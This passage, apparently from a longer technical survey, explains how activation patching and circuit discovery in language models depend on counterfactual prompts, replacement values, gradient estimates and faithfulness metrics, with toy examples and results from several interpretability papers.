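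Most of the LIME results above would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had reported items 4 and 7. The checklist requires less information about the baseline. Researchers must state which one they used, but not why they chose it or what the scores are under a second one. A researcher who studied *x*₁*x*₂ using only the baseline (1, 0) could complete all ten items and still leave readers believing that *x*₁ had no effect on the output.

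## Counterfactual prompts and replacement values inside the network

In activation patching, the source of the replacement activations plays the role of a baseline. This source is usually the model's run on a second prompt. A formula shows how the explanation depends on this second prompt.

### A score with three arguments

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the patching score of a component *e* as

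$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y\big(x, M(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the explained prompt, *x*_corr is the counterfactual prompt, *M* is the activation of *e*, and *Y* is the output, usually a logit difference. The first term is the output on *x* when *e* is set to its value under *x*_corr, and the second is the ordinary output on *x*. A score of −1 means the replacement lowered the output by 1.

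Once all three arguments are fixed, anyone with the model can compute the score exactly. The score depends on all three, though people often speak of "the importance of a head" as if only *e* mattered. A toy version of the Mary and John task shows what this phrase leaves out. Let the output be *P* · *D*. *P* is 1 if the names Mary and John are both present and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 if John is the repeated name, −1 if Mary is, and 0 if no name repeats. A positive output favors "Mary" and a negative one favors "John". On the clean prompt, where John repeats, *P*, *D* and the output are all 1.

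| Change in the counterfactual prompt | *P* | *D* | Score of *P* | Score of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary repeats instead of John | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "park" instead of "store" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who used only the first prompt would report that only *D* matters. With the second prompt, the two components look equally important, and with the third, neither seems to matter. The −2 is larger in magnitude than the whole output because the replacement removes the evidence for the right name and also adds evidence for the rival name.

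*P* scores 0 in the first row only because it has the same value in both runs, as do the components that encode English in the Colosseum example. A component that the model ignores would also score 0. Comparing the component's activations in the two runs tells these cases apart. If the activations are the same, the experiment hasn't tested the component.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactual prompts for the indirect-object task and what each can locate. Changing which name is repeated traces the identity and position of the indirect object. Replacing the repeated name with a third one shows whether the model detects a repetition. Replacing every name is best for confirming a complete circuit. They recommend small changes when exploring and large ones when testing a finished hypothesis.

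The six scores in the table aren't enough to recover the formula, because they would all be the same if the output were *P* + *D* − 1 instead of *P* · *D*. The two formulas differ only when both components change at once. For example, when *P* = *D* = 0, *P* · *D* is 0 and *P* + *D* − 1 is −1. Kadu and colleagues work out how common such blind spots are when components pass on their values linearly. If the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or less, patching one place at a time misses 30% of the dimensions along which they can differ when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. In 185 runs on three real language models, they found no complete blind spots. But in 171 of those runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as large when they patched both places together.

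### Patching in both directions

The replacements so far have put activations from the counterfactual run into the clean one, which researchers call noising. This tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior. In denoising, they run the model on the counterfactual prompt and restore one clean activation to test whether that is sufficient to bring back the original answer.

The two directions can give completely different results. With the three unrelated names, the toy model starts at *P* = *D* = 0 and outputs 0. Restoring either *P* or *D* alone leaves the output at 0, although noising either one changed the output by the full −1. If the counterfactual prompt changes only which name repeats, the two directions give consistent results, since restoring *D* raises the output from −1 to 1.

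Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can identify different components. When a behavior needs both of two components (an AND gate), noising identifies both and denoising identifies neither. When either component is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. They illustrate the AND case with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If random words replace the prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring its output makes everything before it unnecessary.

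Backup heads are an example of the second case in real models. Some of them compensated when Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of a lost effect, so noising would show only the remaining 30%.

Noising is better suited to explaining one output because everything except the patched component still comes from the explained prompt. In denoising, nearly everything comes from the counterfactual prompt, so the result depends even more on which one the researcher picked. Running both is still worthwhile. In the toy model, researchers can tell that *P* and *D* work together because the two methods disagree.

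### Zero, mean, noise or another prompt

A replacement value doesn't have to come from one particular prompt. Consider sentences about Mary and John in which each name is the repeated one half the time. The common options then give these scores for the same clean prompt:

| Replacement value | Score of *P* | Score of *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over the Mary and John sentences | 0 | −1 |
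| Mean over sentences with three unrelated names | −1 | −1 |
| Value from a random Mary and John sentence | 0 | 0 or −2 |

Replacing a component's output with zero removes everything it carries, including information that is the same in every sentence. Replacing it with a mean keeps whatever is constant across the averaged sentences and removes what varies. That is why *P* scores 0 in the second row and −1 in the third. Resampling uses the value from a randomly chosen sentence, which measures how much the output depends on having this sentence's value rather than another's. For *D*, resampling averages −1, like the mean, but any single draw gives 0 or −2.

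A researcher can also create a counterfactual by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words and running the model on the result. This avoids having to write a second prompt, but the noised input can't be put into words. In the toy model, noise might leave *P* at 0.6, as if the names were 60% present.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tie the choice of replacement value to the question being asked. Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and means if they take it as given that the next word is a name and want to know how the model picks the right one.

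### Activations the model never produces

The model's response to a state like *P* = 0.6 may have nothing to do with how the model normally works. Taking replacement values from real sentences doesn't fully remove this problem. When the unrelated names supply the value of *P* but *D* stays at 1, the toy model is in a state where John is both absent and repeated, which no sentence produces even though each value occurs naturally.

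*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that divergent representations are close to unavoidable when researchers patch some of the numbers in an activation and leave the rest. Suppose a pair of numbers always lies within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

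Replacing an activation with an unusual one often does no harm, because the unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues showed how it can do harm by building a tiny network with three hidden units whose activations sum to a score, with a positive score meaning class A. The two natural class A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two class B inputs score 0. The researchers then added the average difference between the classes to the class B activations. Both now scored as class A, which seems to confirm that the difference vector carries the class. But in one of the two cases, the whole score came from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input, so the change worked through a route the network never uses on those inputs.

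The same network shows a risk of mean replacement. The average of its two class A activations scores 0, so the network would classify the average member of class A as class B.

These examples are constructed, but Grant and colleagues also measured activations in real models under three popular intervention methods and found that all three moved them outside their normal range. They add that this doesn't make the conclusions of those methods wrong. An unnatural activation is a bigger problem for a claim about how the model computed its output than for a claim about which outputs are possible.

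### Early tests on language models

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of noise with replacement words. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", earlier work using noise had found a clear peak at a group of middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing one landmark with another, the peak nearly disappeared. Across settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, however, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

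On the indirect object task, word replacement and noise identified different heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers measured the effect on the correct name's probability, word replacement identified three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads, while noise identified two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head.

Zhang and Nanda also examined how noise affects the Name Mover Heads. On clean prompts, these heads give the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. When one name replaces another, the heads still attend to whichever name is now correct. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads under noise brought back only 49% of the normal logit difference, compared with 104% under word replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing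 information, and they recommend replacement words where suitable ones exist.

Their results also depended on which words they replaced. When they changed the second "John", they missed most of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. An investigator who changed only the second "John" would have had no sign that any heads were missing.

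Miller and colleagues extended the comparison from single heads to whole circuits. They list six choices that a researcher makes in a faithfulness test:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into smaller parts;
2. whether to replace a component's whole output, a single edge, or a full path from input to output;
3. the replacement value;
4. whether to replace activations at every token position or only at some;
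5. the direction of patching;
6. whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it.

No two of seven well-known studies had made the same six choices. Miller and colleagues then varied some of these choices for the indirect object circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. When they replaced edges instead of whole outputs, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the full model's. Replacing activations at every position lowered the scores, as did resampling instead of using means. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

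The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Actual scores on single prompts varied this widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

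Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the test, rather than there being one true circuit that some tests measure badly. Their example is a small model whose weights a program compiled directly from a simple algorithm, so the right answer is known. The algorithm computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. The edge isn't needed when its value is resampled from another input, because the position information stays intact, but it is essential when its value is replaced with zeros, because that information is lost.

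An earlier study tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model, and they seemed to fail. The algorithms replaced activations with resampled values, but their results were compared with a circuit defined by replacing activations with zeros. When the reference circuit was also defined by resampling, all three algorithms found it perfectly. Even though the model's computation was fully known, it had two correct circuits, one for each replacement method.

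### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for a replacement value with a better justification. They point out that replacing an activation can hurt a model in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing adds false information, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting what the rest of the network has computed. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they choose the constant that does the least damage:

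$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

*M_A*(*X*, *a*) is the model's output on *X* with component *A* set to *a*, *L* measures how far that output is from the normal one, and *D* is a set of prompts. There is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Replacing an internal value with a constant removes all the information it carried about the particular input, whichever constant is used. If one constant does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing, where the replacement misleads later parts of the network. Resampling removes the same information, because it uses a random value unconnected to the input. Its damage is an average of the damage from fixed values, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant, and any excess is also spoofing.

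If the loss in the toy model is squared error and *D* consists of the Mary and John sentences, the best constant for *P* is 1, which gives a loss of 0, while replacing *P* with zero gives a loss of 1. For *D*, the best constant is 0, which gives a loss of 1. Resampling gives a loss of 2 because it makes the model confidently wrong half the time, and spoofing accounts for half of that loss.

For the median head or MLP layer on the indirect object task, the optimal constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the importance measured with the older methods comes from the replacement itself. Results from the optimal constant agreed best with those from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeros.

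The method still relies on a comparison set, because *a*\* depends on *D*. If *D* contains only the explained prompt, the best constant is the component's own activation on that prompt, so the damage is zero for every component and none appears to matter. Explaining a single output therefore requires choosing other prompts to include in *D*.

### Estimating the score with gradients

Exact scores are expensive. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, which comes to about 6.5 million runs for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores with edge attribution patching, or EAP. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output at the clean prompt:

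$$\hat{S} = \big(M(x_{\text{corr}}) - M(x)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{x}$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all edges. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, as *P* · *D* does when only one factor changes. Where the output has leveled off, EAP can miss an important component, just as the plain gradient can miss an important input feature.

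The standard remedy, EAP-IG, borrows the idea of integrated gradients and averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The version that works best on the MIB benchmark moves the word embeddings of *x* gradually toward those of *x*_corr. A second version moves internal activations instead, and a method that needs less computation averages the slopes at the two ends only.

Moving the embeddings changes every component together, so the result isn't always an estimate of the patching score. In the toy model with the three unrelated names, if *P* and *D* both fall steadily from 1 to 0, they share the credit as *x*₁ and *x*₂ did with the baseline (0, 0). EAP-IG gives each a score of −1/2, while the exact scores are −1. Both sets are defensible. The EAP-IG scores divide the total change in the output between *P* and *D*, while each exact score measures the effect of patching one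 of them alone, so the exact scores don't add up to the total change.

Some shortcuts skip the comparison and measure only how much each component adds to the final score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this on two reward models, which rate answers during the training of language models. A component's contribution did not help predict the effect of replacing it (patching). Over about 695 pairs of answers per model, the rank correlation between the contributions and the measured patching effects was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

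### How much the scores vary

Méloux and colleagues treat the score as a random quantity and measure its spread. They used three tasks: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must continue a date range with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They first computed exact scores, which was feasible only for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, so an edge with an average score of 1 would often score 0.5 or 1.5 on a particular prompt. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise to the existing variation.

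The next experiments measured how this affects circuits. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the same size drawn from the original with repeats allowed. They found a circuit for each sample with EAP-IG and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The average overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs, averaged 0.44, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively.

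These averages aren't quite comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement task. Averaged over the other two tasks, the overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. New datasets also do about as well as paraphrases on circuit error. The overlap of 1.00 for agreement in GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, because those circuits contain a single edge.

Resampling an old dataset changes the circuit more than generating a new one. Part of the reason could be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and the rest of the sample is repeats. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the individual edges in the circuit vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more stable when the wording changes.

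Circuits overlap least when the method changes and the data stays fixed. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven configurations gave the following circuits. The last column compares each with the median circuit, a summary of all seven.

| Estimate of the score | Averaging over prompts | Replacement value | Edges | Overlap with median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 28 | 1.000 |
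| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | counterfactual prompt | 16 | 0.571 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean at each position | 33 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | counterfactual prompt | 10 | 0.086 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | counterfactual prompt | 17 | 0.098 |
| EAP | sum | counterfactual prompt | 23 | 0.417 |
| Slopes at both ends | sum | counterfactual prompt | 16 | 0.419 |

An overlap of 0.086 means the circuits share 3 of 35 edges. On the indirect object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or 1 edge of 14. The circuits there were poor explanations, because they disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Low overlap also occurred among better circuits, where it is more worrying. In GPT-2 small, a 5-edge circuit and a 20-edge circuit both had an error of about 0.1 but shared only one edge.

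Changing the replacement value from the mean to the counterfactual prompt, with everything else fixed, reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 16, all of them among the original 28. The overlap fell to 0.086 only when the researchers also combined the scores by their median instead of their sum, so the replacement value wasn't the main cause of the lowest figures in the table. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, changing the replacement value in the same way didn't alter the circuit.

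Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but edges found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of edges. As a check, they trained small models that used two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

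This makes low overlap less of a problem for claims about what a model computes. But a claim that one particular edge was responsible for an output is still in doubt if a search with a different random sample would have found another edge that works equally well.

### Changing the prompt or changing the comparison

Someone who wants to explain one output has a fixed *x*. Most of the variation above comes from changing *x*, and so it measures how well a finding carries over to other prompts. Only variation in *x*_corr, or in the replacement value that takes its place, bears directly on the explanation of this prompt. The total variance of a score splits into these two parts:

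$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid x)\big]}_{\text{different comparisons, same prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid x]\big)}_{\text{different prompts}}$$

In the exact experiment of Méloux and colleagues, each prompt came with its own counterfactual, so *x* and *x*_corr changed together. The resulting spread, half the mean, therefore includes the effects of both changes. On average, the change in counterfactual could account for anywhere from none to all of it. The bootstrap, new-dataset and paraphrase experiments have the same limitation.

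The ceiling holds only for counterfactual prompts of the kind in that dataset, and switching to another kind can produce much larger changes. In the toy model, the score of *D* goes from −2 to 0 while the explained prompt stays the same.

Another experiment by Méloux and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the comparison. They kept the prompts the same, created *x*_corr by adding noise to the embeddings, and varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Their explanation is that the components that handle a slight disturbance of the input aren't necessarily those that handle its destruction. They recommend reporting results over a range of noise strengths. Each circuit is still based on an average over many prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores for any one prompt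 would change.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of making counterfactual sequences for a model that reads proteins as sequences of letters, one per amino acid, and recognizes repeated stretches. One method masks letters, and another replaces them using BLOSUM, a table of which amino acids tend to substitute for each other in evolution. The circuits from BLOSUM replacements were smaller and lay largely inside the circuits from the other methods. The researchers conclude that the comparison affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. The 16 edges inside the 28 in the greater-than task fit the same pattern. When circuits nest like this, the inner one doesn't depend on the choice between those comparisons.

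### Swapping the letter or the answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test, because two obvious counterfactual prompts both change the correct letter. Suppose the options are "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is correct. The correct answer becomes B if we swap the letters, so that white is labeled B but stays on the first line, or if we swap the contents, so that white moves to the second line.

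Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used both kinds of prompt with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used denoising, copying activations from the clean run into the counterfactual one at the line break after an option. One version of the patch copied the whole activation, and the other copied only its value along a single direction, which they had trained to indicate whether an option is correct. The scores below are for patches between options with the same letter. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original letter's logit, and 0 means it had no effect.

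| Model and patch | Letters swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole activation | 0.937 | 0.178 |
| Llama, correctness direction | 0.870 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, whole activation | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Qwen, correctness direction | 0.450 | 0.380 |

For Llama's whole activation, the conclusion depends on the comparison. These positions seem to hold almost everything needed to restore the answer when the letters are swapped, but little of it when the contents are swapped. Qwen shows a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama's activation also contains information about the option's content, and that this information conflicts with its surroundings when the contents are swapped.

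The correctness direction holds up much better, with similar scores under both kinds of prompt in each model. But its scores were close to zero or negative in every case when the researchers matched options by content instead of by letter.

Wong and colleagues based a two-stage account on these results and on tests of what they could read from the activations. They proposed that the model selects an option soon after processing the last one, but retrieves its letter only shortly before answering. Someone who used only one kind of counterfactual prompt could easily miss one of the stages.

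The clinician with the sarcoidosis question would face the same choice. Labeling avascular necrosis B but leaving it at the top of the list would help show how the model gets from a diagnosis to a letter. Moving it to the second line would also test whether the model favors the first option. Neither change alters the patient's history, so the clinician would need a third counterfactual prompt, with a different disease in place of "sarcoidosis", to find out how the model used that word.

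## Finding a circuit for one prompt with the help of paraphrases

The clinician has one question about one patient, but most methods for finding circuits average over hundreds of prompts. Wu and Barez, whose paper supplied the sarcoidosis example, call a circuit for a single prompt a query circuit. The researcher fixes the number of edges, then looks for a set of that size that reproduces the model's answer when activations from a counterfactual prompt replace those on all other edges. So far this works only for one-token answers, such as the letter A.

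For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez use a counterfactual prompt that keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This removes the relation between the question and the options, so the circuit consists mainly of edges that relate the two. They contrast this with the MIB benchmark, where the counterfactual changes the option labels from letters to numbers, so the circuit consists mostly of edges that match labels.

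With this choice, a query circuit could omit the bias toward the first option that worried the clinician, even if that bias contributed heavily to the answer. The bias would operate in both runs, so the edges that carry it would score close to zero. It would also remain in the replacement activations used outside the circuit.

### Why a single prompt is harder

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average. A capability circuit of the same size, with edge scores averaged over the dataset, recovered about 65%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first averages over separate prompts and the second describes the whole dataset. Circuits were much harder to find for exam questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the standard method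 needed about 100,000 edges, roughly a quarter of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, before its circuits beat randomly chosen edges.

Wu and Barez give two reasons. Gradients on a single prompt are noisy, so EAP-IG, the standard method, can give a high score to an edge that carries nothing relevant, with no other prompts to average out the error. It also scores each edge separately, although an edge's effect depends on which others are in the circuit. Making the estimate for one prompt more precise doesn't help, since the circuits did not improve even with 1,000 integration steps instead of the usual 20.

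### Two measures of faithfulness

The usual measure of a circuit's quality is the normalized faithfulness score (NFS), which is the MIB formula with the counterfactual run as its zero point. Wu and Barez found it too unstable for single exam questions and proposed normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\mathrm{NFS} = \frac{L(C) - L(q')}{L(q) - L(q')}, \qquad \mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(q) - L(C)}{L(q) - L(q')}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

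*L*(*q*) is the model's performance on the explained prompt, *L*(*q*′) is its performance on the counterfactual prompt, and *L*(*C*) is the circuit's performance on the explained prompt. NDF always lies between 0 and 1, and it penalizes a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting the model's performance. The paper compares the two measures on three marketing questions, where *L* is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

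| Question | Edges in circuit | *L*(*q*) | *L*(*q*′) | *L*(*C*) | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model does better without the question (0.39) than with it (0.17), so the denominator is −0.22. The circuit falls 0.08 short of the model, which gives an NDF of 1 − 0.08/0.22 = 0.64. (The paper reports 0.68, which was calculated from unrounded inputs.) The NFS is −0.30/−0.22, or about 1.36. An NFS above 1 normally means the circuit outperforms the model, but this circuit does worse.

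The denominator of both measures depends on the model's score on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose a different counterfactual prompt had given a model score of 0.07 instead of 0.39, and the circuit still scored 0.09. The denominator would shrink to 0.10 and the NDF would fall to 0.2, even though the circuit and its error were unchanged. In practice, the circuit's score would change too.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the NFS from 1, for single sentences in a subject-verb agreement task. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and adding more edges raised it to about 80. The NDF would be 0.73 for the first circuit and 0 for the second. Such extreme values usually occurred on prompts where the denominator was close to zero. The unnormalized gap between circuit and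 model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so a very bad score can accompany a small error. Clipping at zero stops one such prompt from distorting an average, but it doesn't show whether the circuit was slightly or badly wrong. For a single output, researchers should therefore report *L*(*q*), *L*(*q*′) and *L*(*C*) alongside the ratio.

Another problem is that *L* measures performance on the correct option, which may not be the one the model chose. On question 1, the model gives the correct option less probability than the average wrong one, so it must prefer a wrong answer. Suppose A is correct and the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 has the same *L* and a perfect NDF, but it answers C where the model answers B. The main experiments use logits instead of probabilities but average over the wrong options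 in the same way. A better measure for investigating a mistake would compare the option the model chose with another specific option.

### Best-of-N sampling

While looking for better circuits, Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found from one prompt sometimes failed on that prompt, while a circuit found from a paraphrase worked on it. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, makes use of this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt. For exam questions, GPT-4o rewords the question and leaves the options alone.
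2. Score every edge on the original prompt and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of scores.
3. Build a circuit from each set by taking the highest-scoring edges up to the budget.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

Only the exam questions have paraphrases in the ordinary sense. For the indirect object task, the nine paraphrases are randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset, with different names and often different wording. For arithmetic, a paraphrase has the same numbers in a different order, so a sum of two numbers has only one paraphrase.

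Testing ten circuits at every size takes time. Finding and evaluating one circuit for an astronomy question took 132 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for the single-prompt method. Two shortcuts build circuits of additional sizes without running the model again. Interpolated Best-of-N starts with a circuit already found, say one with 2,000 edges, and adds the top-scoring edges from the next larger circuit until it reaches the desired size. BoN-CSM pools the edges of all the circuits found so far and ranks them first by the size of the smallest circuit that contains them, then by score.

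On the MMLU questions, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, had an average NDF of about 0.6. The single-prompt method needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the model, to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges were enough for an NDF of 0.4, which the single-prompt method didn't reach even with 300,000. The two shortcuts did worse than full Best-of-N but clearly better than the single-prompt method.

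Averaging the edge scores over the prompt and its paraphrases, as one would for a capability circuit, did no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. Ten prompts may also be too few to average out the noise. Either way, the improvement comes from testing the candidates on the original prompt and keeping the best one.

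### What selection does to the evidence

The edges of the selected circuit may have been chosen using scores from a paraphrase. Those scores estimate each edge's effect on the paraphrase, so an investigator shouldn't report them as effects on the original prompt. The evidence linking the circuit to the original prompt comes from the final test, which was also used to select the circuit.

The reported NDF is still correct, because the calculation gives the same number every time once the prompt, counterfactual and circuit are fixed. A selected circuit that scores 0.8 does match the model that closely under that test. But selecting the circuit by its score makes a good match weaker evidence of how the model produced its answer. Suppose a circuit that misses the real mechanism has a 5% chance of scoring well anyway. Among ten such circuits, the chance that at least one scores well is about 40%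 if they are independent. Circuits from paraphrases overlap, so the true increase is probably smaller. A rise in the best score as researchers add paraphrases also means little, because adding circuits can't lower the maximum.

Wu and Barez tested whether selection alone could explain their results by building ten circuits from random edges and keeping the best. On the astronomy questions, the best circuit's NDF stayed near 0.2, about the same as for the single-prompt method, until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Choosing the best of ten random circuits therefore falls far short of an NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges.

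Of two other variants, one added random noise to the original prompt's scores, and the other swapped 10% or 30% of the edges in its circuit for random ones. Both could find small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Since random changes also help, part of the gain comes from having several near-copies of a roughly correct circuit to choose from. But the interpolated circuits beat the single-prompt method without being individually selected, so the winners they came from must contain useful edges. They scored lower than full Best-of-N, which suggests that some of a winner's success depends on its exact combination of edges.

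A stricter control would replace the paraphrases with nine unrelated exam questions. If circuits from those questions won as often as circuits from paraphrases, the wording of the paraphrases would have contributed little. Rai and colleagues run a similar control. They sort prompts into groups and find a circuit for each group, then repeat the procedure with random groups to see how much of the apparent structure comes from splitting the data.

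Choosing the more faithful circuit can also mean rejecting the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, then measured how well it reproduced the model's answers on 100 others. On four language-model tasks, the more faithful of two EAP-IG circuits did worse on the new prompts in 24.4% of pairs, though the average loss in those pairs was only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers computed faithfulness with mean activations instead of activations from other prompts, the share of wrong choices rose to 46.2%.

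The researchers trace many of these errors to the replaced activations. A circuit's components receive some inputs that they wouldn't get in a normal run, and one circuit may perform better than another on these inputs for reasons unrelated to the model's usual computation. The researchers selected 100 pairs in which the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness. Restoring some of the original activations outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 of them. Best-of-N ranks its candidates on one prompt with one counterfactual, so its choice among circuits with similar scores is probably even less reliable. However, a query circuit doesn't need to work on other prompts, so worse performance on them matters less than it would for a capability circuit.

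### Whether a match reveals the mechanism

The ten circuits might be variants of one mechanism or ten different ways of producing the same letter. Wu and Barez argue for a common mechanism. For one indirect object prompt, they compared the capability circuit, the circuit from the original prompt, and circuits from five paraphrases, each limited to 500 edges. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, which supports the idea that a single prompt's noise can hide edges that matter. They found similar overlap for five other prompts.

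Random sets of 500 edges would almost never have even one edge common to all seven, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, and every circuit was found with EAP-IG, so the 66 shared edges are ones that this method ranks highly across the task. The overlap doesn't show whether the model could have produced this answer without them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that very different circuits can perform the same task. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, even with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of those in either circuit. Random circuits of these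 sizes would share about 46.

Ranking the correct name higher is an easier test than matching the model's logit difference. A search that optimizes edges directly may also build a circuit that works but that the full model hardly uses. Chen and colleagues think the model contains many valid mechanisms for the task. Under either explanation, a circuit can reproduce an output without being the only, or even the main, way the model produced it.

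Wu and Barez also tested whether their circuits were necessary. They replaced the activations on the circuit's edges, kept all the others, and found that the remaining network had an NDF of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions. They take this as evidence that the critical information flows through the circuit. However, every discovery method gave similar results, including those whose circuits reproduced the answer poorly, so the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

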